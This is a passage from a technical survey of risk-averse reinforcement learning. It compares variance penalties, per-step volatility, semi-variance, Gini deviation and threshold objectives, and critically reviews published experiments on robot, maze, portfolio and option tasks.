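1. Set y to m, the average reward of the current policy.
2. With y fixed, find the policy with the highest expected discounted total of the modified reward r − λr² + 2λry.

Step 2 is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task, so any algorithm for maximising expected reward can solve it, including one that learns from stored data. Neither step can lower m − λν². For parametrised policies, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the score converges and that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero at some iterations.

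The modified reward equals r − λ(r − y)² plus a constant, so it peaks at r = y + 1/(2λ), and the agent is penalised for any single reward far above that value. Luo and colleagues object that the modified reward can discourage visits to good states. Suppose λ = 1 and an agent can receive either 0 at every step or 3 at every step. If it starts with 0, then y = 0, and the modified rewards are 0 and 3 − 9 = −6. It therefore stays with 0 forever, although a constant 3 has a higher mean and the same variance of zero. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the score never falls but not that it rises.

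Zhang and colleagues combined their method with TD3, an algorithm that learns from a store of past transitions, and set y to the average of the last 10,000 rewards. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks, with random noise added to every action. They trained each algorithm ten times, for a million steps each time, and measured the mean and variance of the return over 100 further episodes. The table shows the changes relative to ordinary TD3, for λ = 1. Their version of TRVO used proximal policy optimisation, a simplified successor of TRPO.

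| Task | Their method: mean | Their method: variance | TRVO: mean | TRVO: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −44% | −98% | −87% | −92% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | −85% | −97% |
| Walker | −55% | −88% | −61% | 0% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | −25% | −57% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | −7% | +18% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | −17% | +365% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% | −1% | +30,000,000% |
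| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −12% | +102% |

Their method beat ordinary TD3 in six of the eight tasks and TRVO in seven, measured by mean minus variance of the return. The trade-off is good for the hopper, but the half-cheetah, ant and walker agents lost about half their average return. The Sharpe ratio, which scaling the returns does not affect, rose by 285%, 130% and 30% in these three tasks, so lower returns alone do not explain the drop in variance. Setting λ to 0.5, 1 and 2 cut the hopper's return variance by 93%, 71% and 89%, so a larger penalty did not reliably reduce the variance further. With γ = 0.99, a usual value for these algorithms, the factor in the bound is 10,000, so the bound does little to explain the drop in return variance, which is an experimental finding.

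The algorithms by Tamar, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, and Liu, which penalise return variance directly, learned almost nothing in these tasks, except Liu's on the reacher. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to noise from the squared return and the perturbation-based gradients. But these algorithms also used a simpler training scheme than TD3, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimiser.

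### How much data the substitute needs

In *Finite Sample Analysis of Mean-Volatility Actor-Critic for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Eldowa, Bisi and Restelli (2022) asked whether the penalty slows learning. Their critic can either learn the value of the transformed reward directly, or learn the discounted totals of r and r² separately and combine them with an estimate of m. The second method avoids squaring an estimate inside every reward.

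They proved that the squared size of the gradient falls to ε, apart from an error due to the critic's features, after about ε⁻² log(1/ε) steps. An actor-critic method that maximises only the mean needs the same order of steps. A larger λ increases the errors but does not change this order. The proof requires separate data for m and for the critic. Reducing the gradient's size, rather than its square, to ε takes about ε⁻⁴ steps in all, whereas Sangadi and colleagues need about ε⁻⁴ policy updates for the variance of the discounted return.

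Eldowa and colleagues tested their algorithm on a point that moves along a line towards a target, where larger moves are faster but less precise. Over 60 runs, different values of λ produced different trade-offs between the mean and either variance. TRVO converged within 375,000 steps, while their algorithm had a different frontier after 3 million steps. They suspect it was stuck on a plateau.

### Where the substitute fits and where it misleads

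If every step has the same mean reward, rewards at different steps are uncorrelated and every episode has T steps, then Var(R) = Tν², so both variances give the same ranking of policies. Hedging, in which a trader holds one position to offset changes in another, comes close to this case because a good hedge keeps the gain in every period near the same level. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, report that the single-step variance works well for hedging but not for selling a large holding.

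In the selling task, the reward can be the money received in each period or the change in total value, with unsold lots counted at the current price. Using the second definition instead of the first subtracts the initial value of 60 from every return, so the return variance stays the same, but the variance of single-step rewards depends heavily on the choice.

| Lots sold in periods 1, 2, 3 | Return variance | Single-step variance, money received | Single-step variance, change in value |
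|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 578 | 18 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 25 | 225 | 11.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 125 | 25 | 41.7 |

When the reward is the money received, the order is exactly reversed. Selling everything at once gives rewards of 51, 0 and 0, which are certain but uneven. When the reward is the change in value, the schedule 2, 1, 0 has a higher mean and a lower single-step variance than the immediate sale, so no penalty λ selects it, although it is the only riskless schedule.

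Cacciamani and colleagues found the same in a larger simulation, the sale of a million shares at $50 over five days. TRVO never sold everything at once, even with a very high penalty. They propose measuring each reward's deviation from the mean reward at that particular step, so that predictable changes over time no longer count. With the change in value as the reward, this measure gives 0, 25 and 125 for the three schedules, equal to the return variance. In their simulation, as the penalty rose, agents trained with this measure went from selling evenly to selling everything on the first day.

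For a fixed number of steps T, the return variance is at most T times the sum of the reward variances at each step. The new measure still ignores covariances, so it has the same value whether one coin toss at the start sets every reward or a new toss sets the reward at each step. Cacciamani and colleagues point out that no such bound holds when the episode length is random.

They also tested the measure on a grid where each move gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 35, hazard cells give −35, and 8% of moves are random. Strongly risk-averse agents headed straight for a hazard. Moderately risk-averse agents took the risky short route, then made two extra moves just before the goal. They probably did this because random moves delay some episodes, so the average reward at the fourth step is low and a reward of 35 counts as a large deviation. By the sixth step most episodes can finish, so 35 is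 closer to the average. In an episode without random moves, the delay lowers the return from 32 to 30.

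## Variance-averse agents that give up reward, and other measures of spread

Variance counts a return far above the mean as heavily as one equally far below it. Take a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9. With a variance penalty of λ = 1, the lottery scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the agent prefers a sure 0. The lottery never pays less than 0, so the agent gives up a chance to win 10 without avoiding any loss. Both choices are mean-variance efficient, because the lottery has the higher mean and the sure 0 has the lower variance.

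Raising the prize can make the agent refuse a lottery it would otherwise accept. A prize of g with probability p adds pg to the mean and p(1 − p)g² to the variance, so the agent declines once g exceeds 1/(λ(1 − p)). With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.1, it accepts a prize of 11 and declines a prize of 12. An agent that minimises the expected squared distance from a fixed target ζ makes similar choices. It takes the original lottery only if ζ is above 5, although any ζ of at least 1 satisfies the condition for efficiency.

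### Turning down reward in good episodes

The objection is more serious when the agent can react to its running reward. Suppose the seller follows the schedule 2, 1, 0 and may also give money away at the end. With λ = 0.15, if the seller keeps everything, the returns are 50 or 60 and the score is 51.25. If the seller gives away 3.33 dollars whenever the price has risen, the returns are 50 or 56.67. The mean falls to 53.33, but the variance falls from 25 to 11.1, and the score rises to 51.67.

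Let m be the mean return. If an episode has probability p and total reward w, adding a small amount ε to w raises the mean by pε and the variance by about 2pε(w − m). This benefits the agent only if w is below m + 1/(2λ), the target that corresponds to the variance penalty λ. If w is above the target, the agent does better by giving up some reward.

This is why an optimal policy for non-negative rewards has a saturation point, beyond which it minimises its expected further reward. Piribauer and colleagues prove this by considering a policy that has collected a reward of w in some branch of the task and still takes an action with more than the minimum expected further reward. Switching to the minimum in that branch lowers the mean by a limited amount, but it also reduces the variance by an amount that grows in proportion to w. For large w the reduction in variance outweighs the loss in mean,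 so the original policy was not optimal. The branch must have a probability of at most ½, which the definition of the saturation point ensures. If every episode led there, extra reward would raise the mean as much as the total and add no variance.

Extra reward in lucky episodes also moves the mean further from the returns of unlucky ones. This second effect matters for some alternatives to variance.

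The same theorem holds for an agent that accumulates costs and wants a low mean and a low variance. Such an agent minimises further cost after a high-cost start, as a user would wish, but it may waste money after a low-cost start. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the agent incurs a cost of 0 or 1, and the agent can then add a cost of 1. With λ = 3, never adding the cost gives a mean of ½, a variance of ¼ and a score of −1.25. Adding it only after a 0 makes the total always 1, which gives a better score of −1.

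Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, call this a conceptual flaw. In their view, a risk-averse agent should make poor results rare without discouraging further reward in good episodes. In some uses, though, a high total is itself a problem. Piribauer and colleagues mention energy grids, where surplus energy is hard to store. A grid operator may want the agent to hold back, while a seller of shares does not.

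### When variance is enough

If returns are normally distributed, variance and other common measures of spread rank policies with the same mean in the same order. The distribution is symmetric, so half the variance comes from returns below the mean, and the other measures are fixed multiples of the standard deviation. For example, the average distance from the mean is about 0.80 standard deviations. Maximizing expected exponential utility is also equivalent in this case to maximizing the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

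A return that sums many small, nearly independent rewards is close to normally distributed, as is the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. Many episodic tasks do not meet these conditions, because one early event affects all later rewards, one large reward at the goal outweighs the rest, or the length of the episode is random. In the one-state task that ends with probability 0.1 at each step, the number of steps has mean 10 and variance 90. A normal distribution with this mean and variance would give a 15% chance of a negative number of steps.

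Optimisation can also make normal returns non-normal. Suppose the return is normal with a standard deviation of 1/(2λ), and the agent may discard any part of it at the end of the episode. The best mean-variance policy then discards something in about 18% of episodes, so the resulting returns are no longer normal. A user with exponential utility would never discard anything, because that utility always rises with the return. The normal-distribution defence therefore holds only if every available policy has normal returns, including policies that react to the running reward.

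The other defence is that a quadratic approximates most people's utility well enough, as in the portfolio comparison by Kroll, Levy and Markowitz. The approximation is accurate when returns stay close to the mean. For logarithmic utility, the gain from raising a typical return by a fraction x is approximately x − x²/2. When the seller sells one lot per period, every return lies within 27% of the mean, and the error is below 0.01. For a return three times the typical one, the approximation gives a gain of 0, while the true gain is 1.10. An episode that can end in a crash or a successful landing may have returns this far apart, so the portfolio evidence does not apply to it.

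### Semi-variance, absolute deviation and a fixed threshold

Baier and colleagues looked for a penalty whose optimal policies keep maximising reward even after accumulating a lot of it. They assume that rewards are non-negative whole numbers and that every episode ends.

Semi-variance averages the squared shortfall below the mean and counts returns above it as 0. For the lottery it is 0.9, so with λ = 1 the lottery scores 0.1 and the agent takes it. But an agent penalized for semi-variance can still give up reward, because a higher mean makes every shortfall larger. For any λ, Baier and colleagues choose a whole number k greater than 1/λ. The agent receives k for each success in a series that continues with probability ½, and after at least one success it may take one extra unit. Half of all episodes end with nothing, and the mean is at least k. Suppose the agent already has at least 2k in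 a branch that occurs with probability q, and takes the extra unit there. The mean rises by q and the semi-variance by at least kq. Since λk is above 1, the score falls, however much the agent already has.

A semi-variance penalty can also make randomising worthwhile, which a variance penalty never does. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 40 and a fair gamble on 0 or 100, with λ = 0.01. The sure amount scores 40 and the gamble scores 37.5, but an agent that gambles with probability 0.206 scores about 40.2.

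The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the return from its mean. It is 1.8 for the lottery, which the agent accepts if λ is below 0.56. Baier and colleagues proved that for λ up to ½ an optimal policy can always maximise further reward once the running reward exceeds the highest available mean. The deviation is twice the average shortfall below the mean. Extra reward in episodes above the mean that raises the mean by q therefore raises the deviation by at most 2q and the penalty by at most 2λq, which is no more than the gain of q if λ is at most ½. The result fails for any λ above ½. If an episode pays nothing with probability 1 − p, where p is at most 1/3, and the mean is at most 1, the score is the mean times 1 − 2λ(1 − p). This factor is negative when p is small enough, so the agent minimises its reward.

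Using only the part of the deviation below the mean halves the penalty, which simply moves the limit on λ to 1.

The third replacement does not involve the mean at all. The user fixes a threshold t, and each episode scores

u(R) = R − λ × max(t − R, 0).

This score always rises with R, so the agent takes the lottery for every λ and t. An ordinary planning method can find the best policy if the state includes the running reward w up to t. The agent starts with u(0) = −λt, and a reward r that takes it from w to w + r counts as u(w + r) − u(w). Above t, this equals r. Other penalties for falling below t, such as the squared shortfall, work the same way. Since the objective is an average over single episodes, a policy gradient method can estimate its gradient from one episode.

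Among the fixed schedules, this penalty leads the agent to choose the one each seller with debts needs. With t = 48 and λ above 4/3, the agent chooses the schedule 2, 1, 0. With t = 51 and λ above 8, it sells everything at once. A mean absolute deviation penalty within the safe range never leads it to choose the immediate sale, because even at λ = ½ the schedule 2, 1, 0 scores 52.5 and the immediate sale scores 51.

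| Penalty | Behaviour after a high total | Can randomising help? | Exact optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | minimises further reward | no | exponential memory; EXPTIME-hard |
| Semi-variance | may minimise further reward, for every λ | yes | no algorithm given |
| Mean absolute deviation, λ ≤ ½ | maximises further reward | yes, according to Baier and colleagues | a quadratic program of exponential size |
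| Shortfall below t | maximises further reward | no | time polynomial in the size of the task and the value of t |

Even evaluating a fixed policy is harder with the mean absolute deviation or the threshold score than with variance. Variance needs only linear equations, but the mean absolute deviation depends on how the probability is divided around the mean. Baier and colleagues proved that deciding whether it exceeds a given value is PP-hard, even in a task without loops or choices, so a polynomial-time method would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The same holds for the threshold score, but a table of running totals is enough to compute it when t is small.

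Baier and colleagues tested the running time on models of protocols for networked computers. With a threshold of 13, the largest model had about 18 million states, or 240 million with the running reward included, and the calculation took about 40 minutes. For the mean absolute deviation with λ = 0.4, models with up to 200,000 states took less than 200 seconds. They left it to later work to examine whether the resulting policies are sensibly cautious.

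### Gini deviation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, replaced variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between the returns R and R′ of two independent episodes:

GD = ½ E|R − R′|.

Variance is half the average *squared* distance, ½ E[(R − R′)²]. The Gini deviation has the same units as the reward, so multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the deviation by 100, and the user can keep the same λ. The lottery's Gini deviation is 0.9.

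An agent that maximises the mean return minus λ times the Gini deviation never gains by discarding reward if λ is at most 1. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so the mean minus the Gini deviation is the expected value of the smaller of two independent returns. For λ up to 1, the objective is a weighted average of this quantity and the mean, and more reward in any episode cannot lower either. This guarantee fails for λ above 1. At λ = 1.2, which Luo and colleagues used in a maze, the best 8% of episodes have a negative weight in the objective.

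The Gini deviation is also only weakly sensitive to rare disasters. A loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001 has a variance of 999 but a Gini deviation of only 0.999. With λ = 1, an agent that penalizes the Gini deviation values this risk at about −2, as if the loss were twice as likely. The 2023 paper and the later comparison both state that the variance is at least √3 times the Gini deviation. This inequality is true for the standard deviation, but it cannot hold for the variance at every scale, because shrinking the rewards shrinks the variance faster than the Gini deviation.

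The gradient has a simple form. The probability of a pair of episodes is the product of their probabilities, so its gradient has two equal terms, which cancel the factor ½:

∇GD = E[|R − R′| z],

where z is the gradient of the log-probability of the first episode's actions. For variance, the formula has (R − R′)² in place of |R − R′|. An episode far from the others therefore has less influence than it would under variance.

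Luo and colleagues derived their gradient from quantiles, the returns below which given fractions of episodes fall. Their estimate sorts the returns of a batch and treats them as evenly spaced quantiles, which introduces a bias. In 2025, Luo and colleagues gave an unbiased version that weights episode i by

2 × (average of max(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) over the other episodes j) − b − Rᵢ,

where b is an upper bound on the return. Since 2 max(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) = Rᵢ + Rⱼ + |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, this is the average distance to the other returns plus terms that average out. In the experiments, b was the highest return in the batch. That return depends on the episodes themselves, so a small bias comes back.

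The 2023 experiments began with a maze of 6 × 6 cells. Each move gives −1, except that one cell on the shortest route gives −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A longer, safe route avoids this cell. The variance gradient estimated from two separate sets of episodes worked well when the goal reward was 20. It failed when the goal reward was 40, though the return variance of the safe route was still zero. The method of Liu and colleagues also did worse with the larger reward, and the method of Tamar and colleagues never reached the goal with either reward. The agent with the Gini penalty learned the safe route with both.

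The Gini agent's advantage was larger in a simulated moon landing, where landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the reward. It earned about as much as an agent trained only on the mean and landed on the left more often. None of the variance methods, including the one that penalises single-step variance, learned to land properly.

In three simulated robot tasks, the Gini agent earned more reward than the agents that penalised return variance and spent less time in the noisy regions. Each of its updates needs a batch of at least ten episodes.

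### Nine measures compared

The 2025 study by Luo and colleagues covers nine measures of spread. Besides those already described, it includes the average distance from the median and the square root of the semi-variance. The inter-quantile range is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles of return. CVaR deviation is the mean return minus the average of the worst 20% of returns.

The table lists all nine and includes the lottery to test whether the penalty applies to gains. The next-to-last column gives the λ that Luo and colleagues used in a similar maze with normally distributed noise on the risky cell.

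| Measure | Penalty for the lottery | Agent takes the lottery if λ is below | λ in the maze | Learned the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | no |
| Semi-variance | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.1 | no |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 0.33 | 0.7 | yes |
| Root of semi-variance | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.2 | yes |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.8 | yes |
| Distance from the median | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | yes |
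| Gini deviation | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.0 | yes |
| Inter-quantile range | 0 | any value | 0.3 | yes |
| CVaR deviation | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | yes |

Three of the settings that succeeded in the maze would make the agent refuse the lottery: those for the standard deviation, the root of the semi-variance and the mean absolute deviation. It would refuse however large the prize, because all three measures scale with the reward. The experiments could not reveal this, because the agent could avoid the noise in their tasks while giving up little or no reward, and no task offered a chance of gain without a risk of loss.

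Luo and colleagues also tried three other kinds of noise in the maze, with ten training runs for each measure. CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean absolute deviation and the root of the semi-variance were reliable throughout, and learning was slightly faster with CVaR deviation. The standard deviation worked well only when the noise was close to normal. Learning with the inter-quantile range was slow when rare outliers lay outside the range it measures. The distance from the median worked poorly when many returns equalled the median, because their contributions to the gradient cancelled.

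In the moon landing, now with noise of standard deviation 100, agents trained with the same four measures landed on the left more than 80% of the time. Agents trained with the standard deviation or the distance from the median did so less than 60% of the time. In the half-cheetah task, every measure except variance and semi-variance led to higher returns than training on the mean alone. The inter-quantile range was best at avoiding the noisy region in that task, but it was extremely sensitive to λ in the maze.

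In the maze, the gradients for variance and semi-variance were much noisier than those for the other measures. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the squared terms. A baseline would make their variance estimate less noisy, but the semi-variance estimate, which already uses distances from the mean, also failed.

The choice of λ probably contributed. In the moon landing, a policy that always lands on the right has an extra variance of 10,000. With the λ of 0.4 used for variance, the penalty is 4,000 points, while a successful landing earns 100. The Gini penalty for the same noise, with λ = 0.6, is about 34 points. To match that with variance, λ would have to be about 0.0034, but the smallest value Luo and colleagues tried was 0.2.

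## What the experiments on return variance show

In most tests of the measures of spread, the agent could avoid the noise with little or no loss of mean return. An investor who avoids risk usually gives up income, so an investment task is a better test of the trade-off between mean and variance. Tamar et al. built a small one for their 2012 paper, and Liu et al. and Kato et al. later used it to compare their own algorithms with earlier ones.

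### An investor with locked-up money

The investor starts with all the money in a liquid asset, which pays fixed interest and can be sold at any time. At each step the investor may move a fixed fraction of the total into a riskier asset, which cannot be sold until it matures several steps later. The riskier asset's interest rate switches at random between a low and a high value, and the borrower has a small chance of defaulting and paying nothing back. In the 2012 version, the reward is the logarithm of the investment's growth at each step, because these logarithms add up over an episode.

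In Kato and colleagues' version, an episode has 50 periods. The liquid asset grows by a factor of 1.001 per period. After four periods, the riskier asset pays 1.1 or 2 times the sum invested, depending on the interest rate. Each purchase of it uses a fifth of the capital and defaults with probability 0.05. The interest rate switches between its two levels with probability 0.1 per period, so each rate lasts ten periods on average and affects many purchases in a row. Much of the return variance therefore comes from covariances between rewards.

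An investor who never buys the riskier asset earns a return of about 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 over the episode, with no variance. This policy is a useful reference point for all the results on the task.

### Why the Sharpe ratio led to almost no investment

Tamar and colleagues trained one policy to maximize the mean return, one to maximize the mean return with a variance of at most 20, and one to maximize the Sharpe ratio. They plotted the three distributions of returns but gave no table of means and variances. The policy trained only on the mean took more risk and gained more than the one with the variance limit. The policy trained on the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the riskier asset. Tamar and colleagues suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent.

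This result follows from the definition of the ratio. Suppose the investor earns 0.05 in riskless interest per episode and, with probability q, makes one risky purchase whose gain has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.4. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.375 for q = 1, about 1.2 for q = 0.01 and about 12 for q = 0.0001. It grows without limit as q approaches zero, because the mean still includes the interest while the standard deviation approaches zero. Subtracting the riskless 0.05 from the mean first, as Ma and colleagues do, reverses the order. The ratio is then 0.25 for q = 1 and 0.024 for q = 0.01.

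Tamar and colleagues gave each action a small minimum probability because their algorithm for the ratio requires a positive variance. The agent could therefore buy very rarely, but it could not stop buying entirely.

### One best setting per method

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on three tasks against plain policy gradient, which maximises only the mean, and the method of Tamar and colleagues. The tasks were the portfolio, an option that the holder can exercise at any time before a deadline, and an optimal stopping problem in which a buyer either accepts the current price or pays a fee to wait for the next one. The buyer's return is minus the total cost. They chose λ for each method by grid search.

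| Method | Portfolio: mean | Portfolio: standard deviation | Option: mean | Option: standard deviation | Stopping: mean | Stopping: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra variable (Liu) | 29.754 | 0.325 | 0.2478 | 0.00482 | −1.4767 | 0.00456 |
| Two timescales (Tamar) | 28.575 | 0.857 | 0.2240 | 0.00694 | −2.8553 | 0.00415 |
| Plain policy gradient | 29.170 | 1.177 | 0.2477 | 0.00922 | −1.4769 | 0.00754 |

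The new algorithm dominates plain policy gradient in all three tasks and the two-timescale method in two. The exception is the stopping task, where the two-timescale method has a slightly smaller standard deviation but an average cost almost twice as high.

However, a fully trained agent that maximises only the mean cannot have a lower mean than one that also accounts for variance. In the portfolio task, plain policy gradient's mean was 0.58 lower, so it had not found the policy with the highest mean. Two other solvers that Liu and colleagues applied to their reformulated objective also had higher means than plain policy gradient (29.679 and 29.340). Some of the advantage may therefore come from better training rather than a better trade-off between mean and variance.

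The comparison also includes only one point per method, so it cannot show whether one method's frontier lies above another's. The plots show each method's returns as a normal distribution with the measured mean and variance. Liu and colleagues point out that the returns need not be normal, and a normal curve would hide a small chance of a large loss from defaults.

### Targets, limits and penalties over 100,000 episodes

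Kato and colleagues trained agents to minimise the squared distance from a target ζ. They compared these agents with plain policy gradient, Tamar and colleagues' method with a variance limit b, and Liu and colleagues' method with a variance penalty λ, testing each trained policy on 100,000 episodes of the portfolio task. The last column below follows from a second set of results, described later.

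| Training objective | Mean | Variance | Variance implied by the squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 6.729 | 32.551 | 41.0 |
| Target ζ = 10 | 6.394 | 31.210 | 40.4 |
| Target ζ = 6 | 4.106 | 24.424 | 30.6 |
| Target ζ = 4 | 2.189 | 18.518 | 22.0 |
| Limit b = 80 | 6.709 | 32.586 | – |
| Limit b = 50 | 2.851 | 21.573 | – |
| Penalty λ = 10 | 0.333 | 15.992 | – |
| Penalty λ = 100 | 0.316 | 15.883 | – |

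Lowering the target lowers both the mean and the variance, as the theory predicts. Going from plain policy gradient to a target of 4 reduces the variance by 43% but the mean by 67%. If the returns were normally distributed, the chance of a negative return would rise from about 12% to about 31%, so plain policy gradient, despite its larger variance, would be the better choice for an investor who wants to avoid a loss.

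The means and variances in the table do not support Kato and colleagues' claim that their method gives more efficient portfolios in almost all cases. No target policy dominates any policy trained with a variance limit or a penalty. Among the eight policies, those with higher variance also have higher means, except that plain policy gradient dominates the policy with b = 80. Even that difference is within the sampling error, since with 100,000 episodes the standard error is about 0.02 for each mean and, for normal returns, about 0.15 for each variance.

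Mixing two of the ζ policies gives a slightly lower variance than the b = 50 policy at the same mean. An agent that follows the ζ = 6 policy in 35% of episodes and the ζ = 4 policy in the rest has a mean of 2.851 and a variance of 21.39, compared with 21.57 for the b = 50 policy. This difference is about the size of the sampling error, so the claim of greater efficiency depends on the paper's scatter plot, which covers many more settings of b, λ and ζ.

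### Settings that do not test the other methods

The two variance limits in the table, 80 and 50, should have no effect, because plain policy gradient already has a variance of only 32.6. The agent with b = 80 behaves as expected, but the one with b = 50 has a mean of 2.851, although a policy with a mean of 6.729 also satisfies the limit. Early in training, the running estimate of the variance can overshoot while the estimated mean still lags behind, which may have triggered the penalty. A test of how well the method controls variance would need limits below 32.6, such as 25 and 18.

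The values of λ in the table, 10 and 100, have the opposite problem because they put almost all the weight on variance. By the relation ζ = J + 1/(2λ), where J is the policy's mean, the targets 10, 6 and 4 correspond to λ between about 0.14 and 0.28. The policies for λ = 10 and λ = 100 are nearly identical and give little evidence of how the method performs in the range that the targets cover.

The trained policies are also far from optimal for their own objective, the mean return minus λ times its variance. With λ = 10, the trained policy scores 0.333 − 159.92, or about −160, while never buying the riskier asset would score about 0.05. An agent that follows the plain policy gradient policy in 4% of episodes and never buys in the rest also does better, with a mean of about 0.32 and a variance of about 3, compared with about 16 for the trained policy.

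The training set-up may have contributed. Kato and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero, and a network whose parameters are all zero chooses both actions with equal probability. Weight decay therefore works against learning a policy that almost never buys. This would affect all the methods, but especially those set to avoid variance most strongly.

### Two sets of figures that disagree

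A second table gives the average squared distance of the return from targets of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. For targets of 6, 4 and 2, the agent trained for that target has the smallest squared distance of any agent listed. For a target of 4, for example, its distance is 25.3, compared with 48.4 for plain policy gradient. Plain policy gradient does better than the agent trained for the target when the target is 10 (51.7 against 53.4) or 8 (42.6 against 43.4). Kato and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method succeeded in minimising these errors.

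The squared distances also provide a check on the variances, since each equals the variance plus the squared gap between mean and target. For plain policy gradient, the squared distances from 10 and 8 are 51.669 and 42.586. Their difference implies a mean of 6.729, which matches the first table. Subtracting (10 − 6.729)² = 10.7 from 51.669 gives a variance of 41.0, but the printed variance is 32.551. The implied means for the target policies also match the printed ones, but the implied variances are 19 to 29% larger than those printed.

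The paper does not explain the difference, which affects the ranking. If the implied variances and the figures for the other methods are correct, the policy with b = 50 dominates the one with ζ = 4. But the same error may affect the other methods' variances. Squared distances are also reported for a policy with a target of 2, which has an implied mean of 0.50 and an implied variance of 15.2. On these figures, that policy dominates both policies trained with a penalty.

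### The option: almost no trade-off to find

In the option task of Kato and colleagues, the holder has the right to sell an asset at a price of 1 and the right to buy it at 1.5. The asset's price starts at 1 and, in each of 20 steps, rises with probability 0.45 or falls with probability 0.55. The holder decides when to exercise.

| Training objective | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0.353 | 0.099 |
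| Target ζ = 1.6 | 0.352 | 0.098 |
| Target ζ = 0.8 | 0.341 | 0.092 |
| Target ζ = 0.4 | 0.322 | 0.083 |
| Limit b = 1 | 0.352 | 0.102 |
| Limit b = 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.096 |
| Penalty λ = 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.088 |
| Penalty λ = 100 | 0.335 | 0.089 |

All eight policies lie close to a single curve, with means between 0.322 and 0.353. The policy with ζ = 1.6 dominates the one with b = 1, but only by 0.004 in variance. Both variance limits again exceed the variance of plain policy gradient. The two values of λ differ by a factor of 1,000 but give almost the same policy, so λ did not control the trade-off here. For λ = 100, the trained policy scores about −8.6, while exercising the option immediately would score 0 because it always pays 0.

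The squared distances from the targets hardly differ either. For a target of 1, for example, the squared distance is 0.520 for plain policy gradient and 0.523 for the agent trained for that target. Kato and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of controlling mean and variance in this task, where maximising the mean alone brings the return closest to a high target.

The option results of Kato and colleagues also differ from those of Liu and colleagues, although they used the same price parameters. Plain policy gradient had a standard deviation of about 0.31 in Kato's paper and 0.009 in Liu's. The smaller figure is 4% of the mean, which is surprisingly low for single episodes because the payoff depends on a random price. Liu's figures may describe averages over batches of episodes. In the portfolio task, where Kato's paper also follows Liu's parameters, the mean of plain policy gradient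 is 29.2 in one paper and 6.7 in the other, so results from one paper can't be used as a baseline for the other.

### Real stock returns

Kato and colleagues also tested their method on the Fama–French data, monthly returns of groups of US shares that financial researchers often use as a benchmark. One dataset has 25 groups formed by company size and the ratio of book value to market value, another has 100 groups formed the same way, and a third has 48 industries. The agent sees each group's returns over the past 12 months and divides its money among the groups. An episode lasts 12 months, and the test period runs from July 2000 to June 2020.

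The table compares the three target policies with an equal division of money among all groups. Returns are in per cent per month, and the Sharpe ratio is annualised.

| Data | Portfolio | Mean | Variance | Sharpe ratio, 2000–2020 | Sharpe ratio, 2000–2010 | Sharpe ratio, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 groups | equal weights | 0.80 | 28.62 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| | ζ = 0.5 | 1.02 | 18.63 | 0.82 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
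| | ζ = 0.75 | 0.81 | 12.39 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| | ζ = 1.5 | 1.25 | 15.02 | 1.12 | 1.61 | 0.76 |
| 48 industries | equal weights | 0.81 | 22.91 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| | ζ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 11.50 | 1.01 | 1.82 | 0.53 |
| | ζ = 0.75 | 1.03 | 19.72 | 0.80 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| | ζ = 1.5 | 0.94 | 32.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100 groups | equal weights | 0.81 | 29.36 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| | ζ = 0.5 | 1.36 | 20.05 | 1.05 | 1.52 | 0.73 |
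| | ζ = 0.75 | 0.95 | 15.50 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| | ζ = 1.5 | 1.09 | 14.81 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 0.36 |

Over the whole period, a target policy had the highest Sharpe ratio in each dataset, including against the other learning methods and Markowitz's classical portfolio. The classical portfolio did worst, with ratios of 0.05 or 0.06. It used means and covariances estimated from 120 months of data. With a monthly standard deviation of about 5, a mean estimated from that much data has a standard error of almost 0.5, as large as most of the differences between the portfolios in the table.

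Nearly all of the target policies' advantage comes from the first decade. All nine beat equal weights between 2000 and 2010, but seven did worse than equal weights between 2010 and 2020. In the second decade, a target policy had the highest ratio of all methods on only one dataset. The policy with ζ = 1.5 on 100 groups went from the best ratio in its dataset to one of the two lowest. The rewards exclude trading costs, which a portfolio that changes every month would incur.

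The target did not control the trade-off between mean and variance as it should in theory. On 25 groups, the highest target gave the highest mean and a lower variance than the lowest target. On 48 industries, the variance rose with the target but the mean did not. On 100 groups, the lowest target gave the highest mean and the highest variance. Kato and colleagues concede that mean and variance are hard to control here because real markets are hard to predict.

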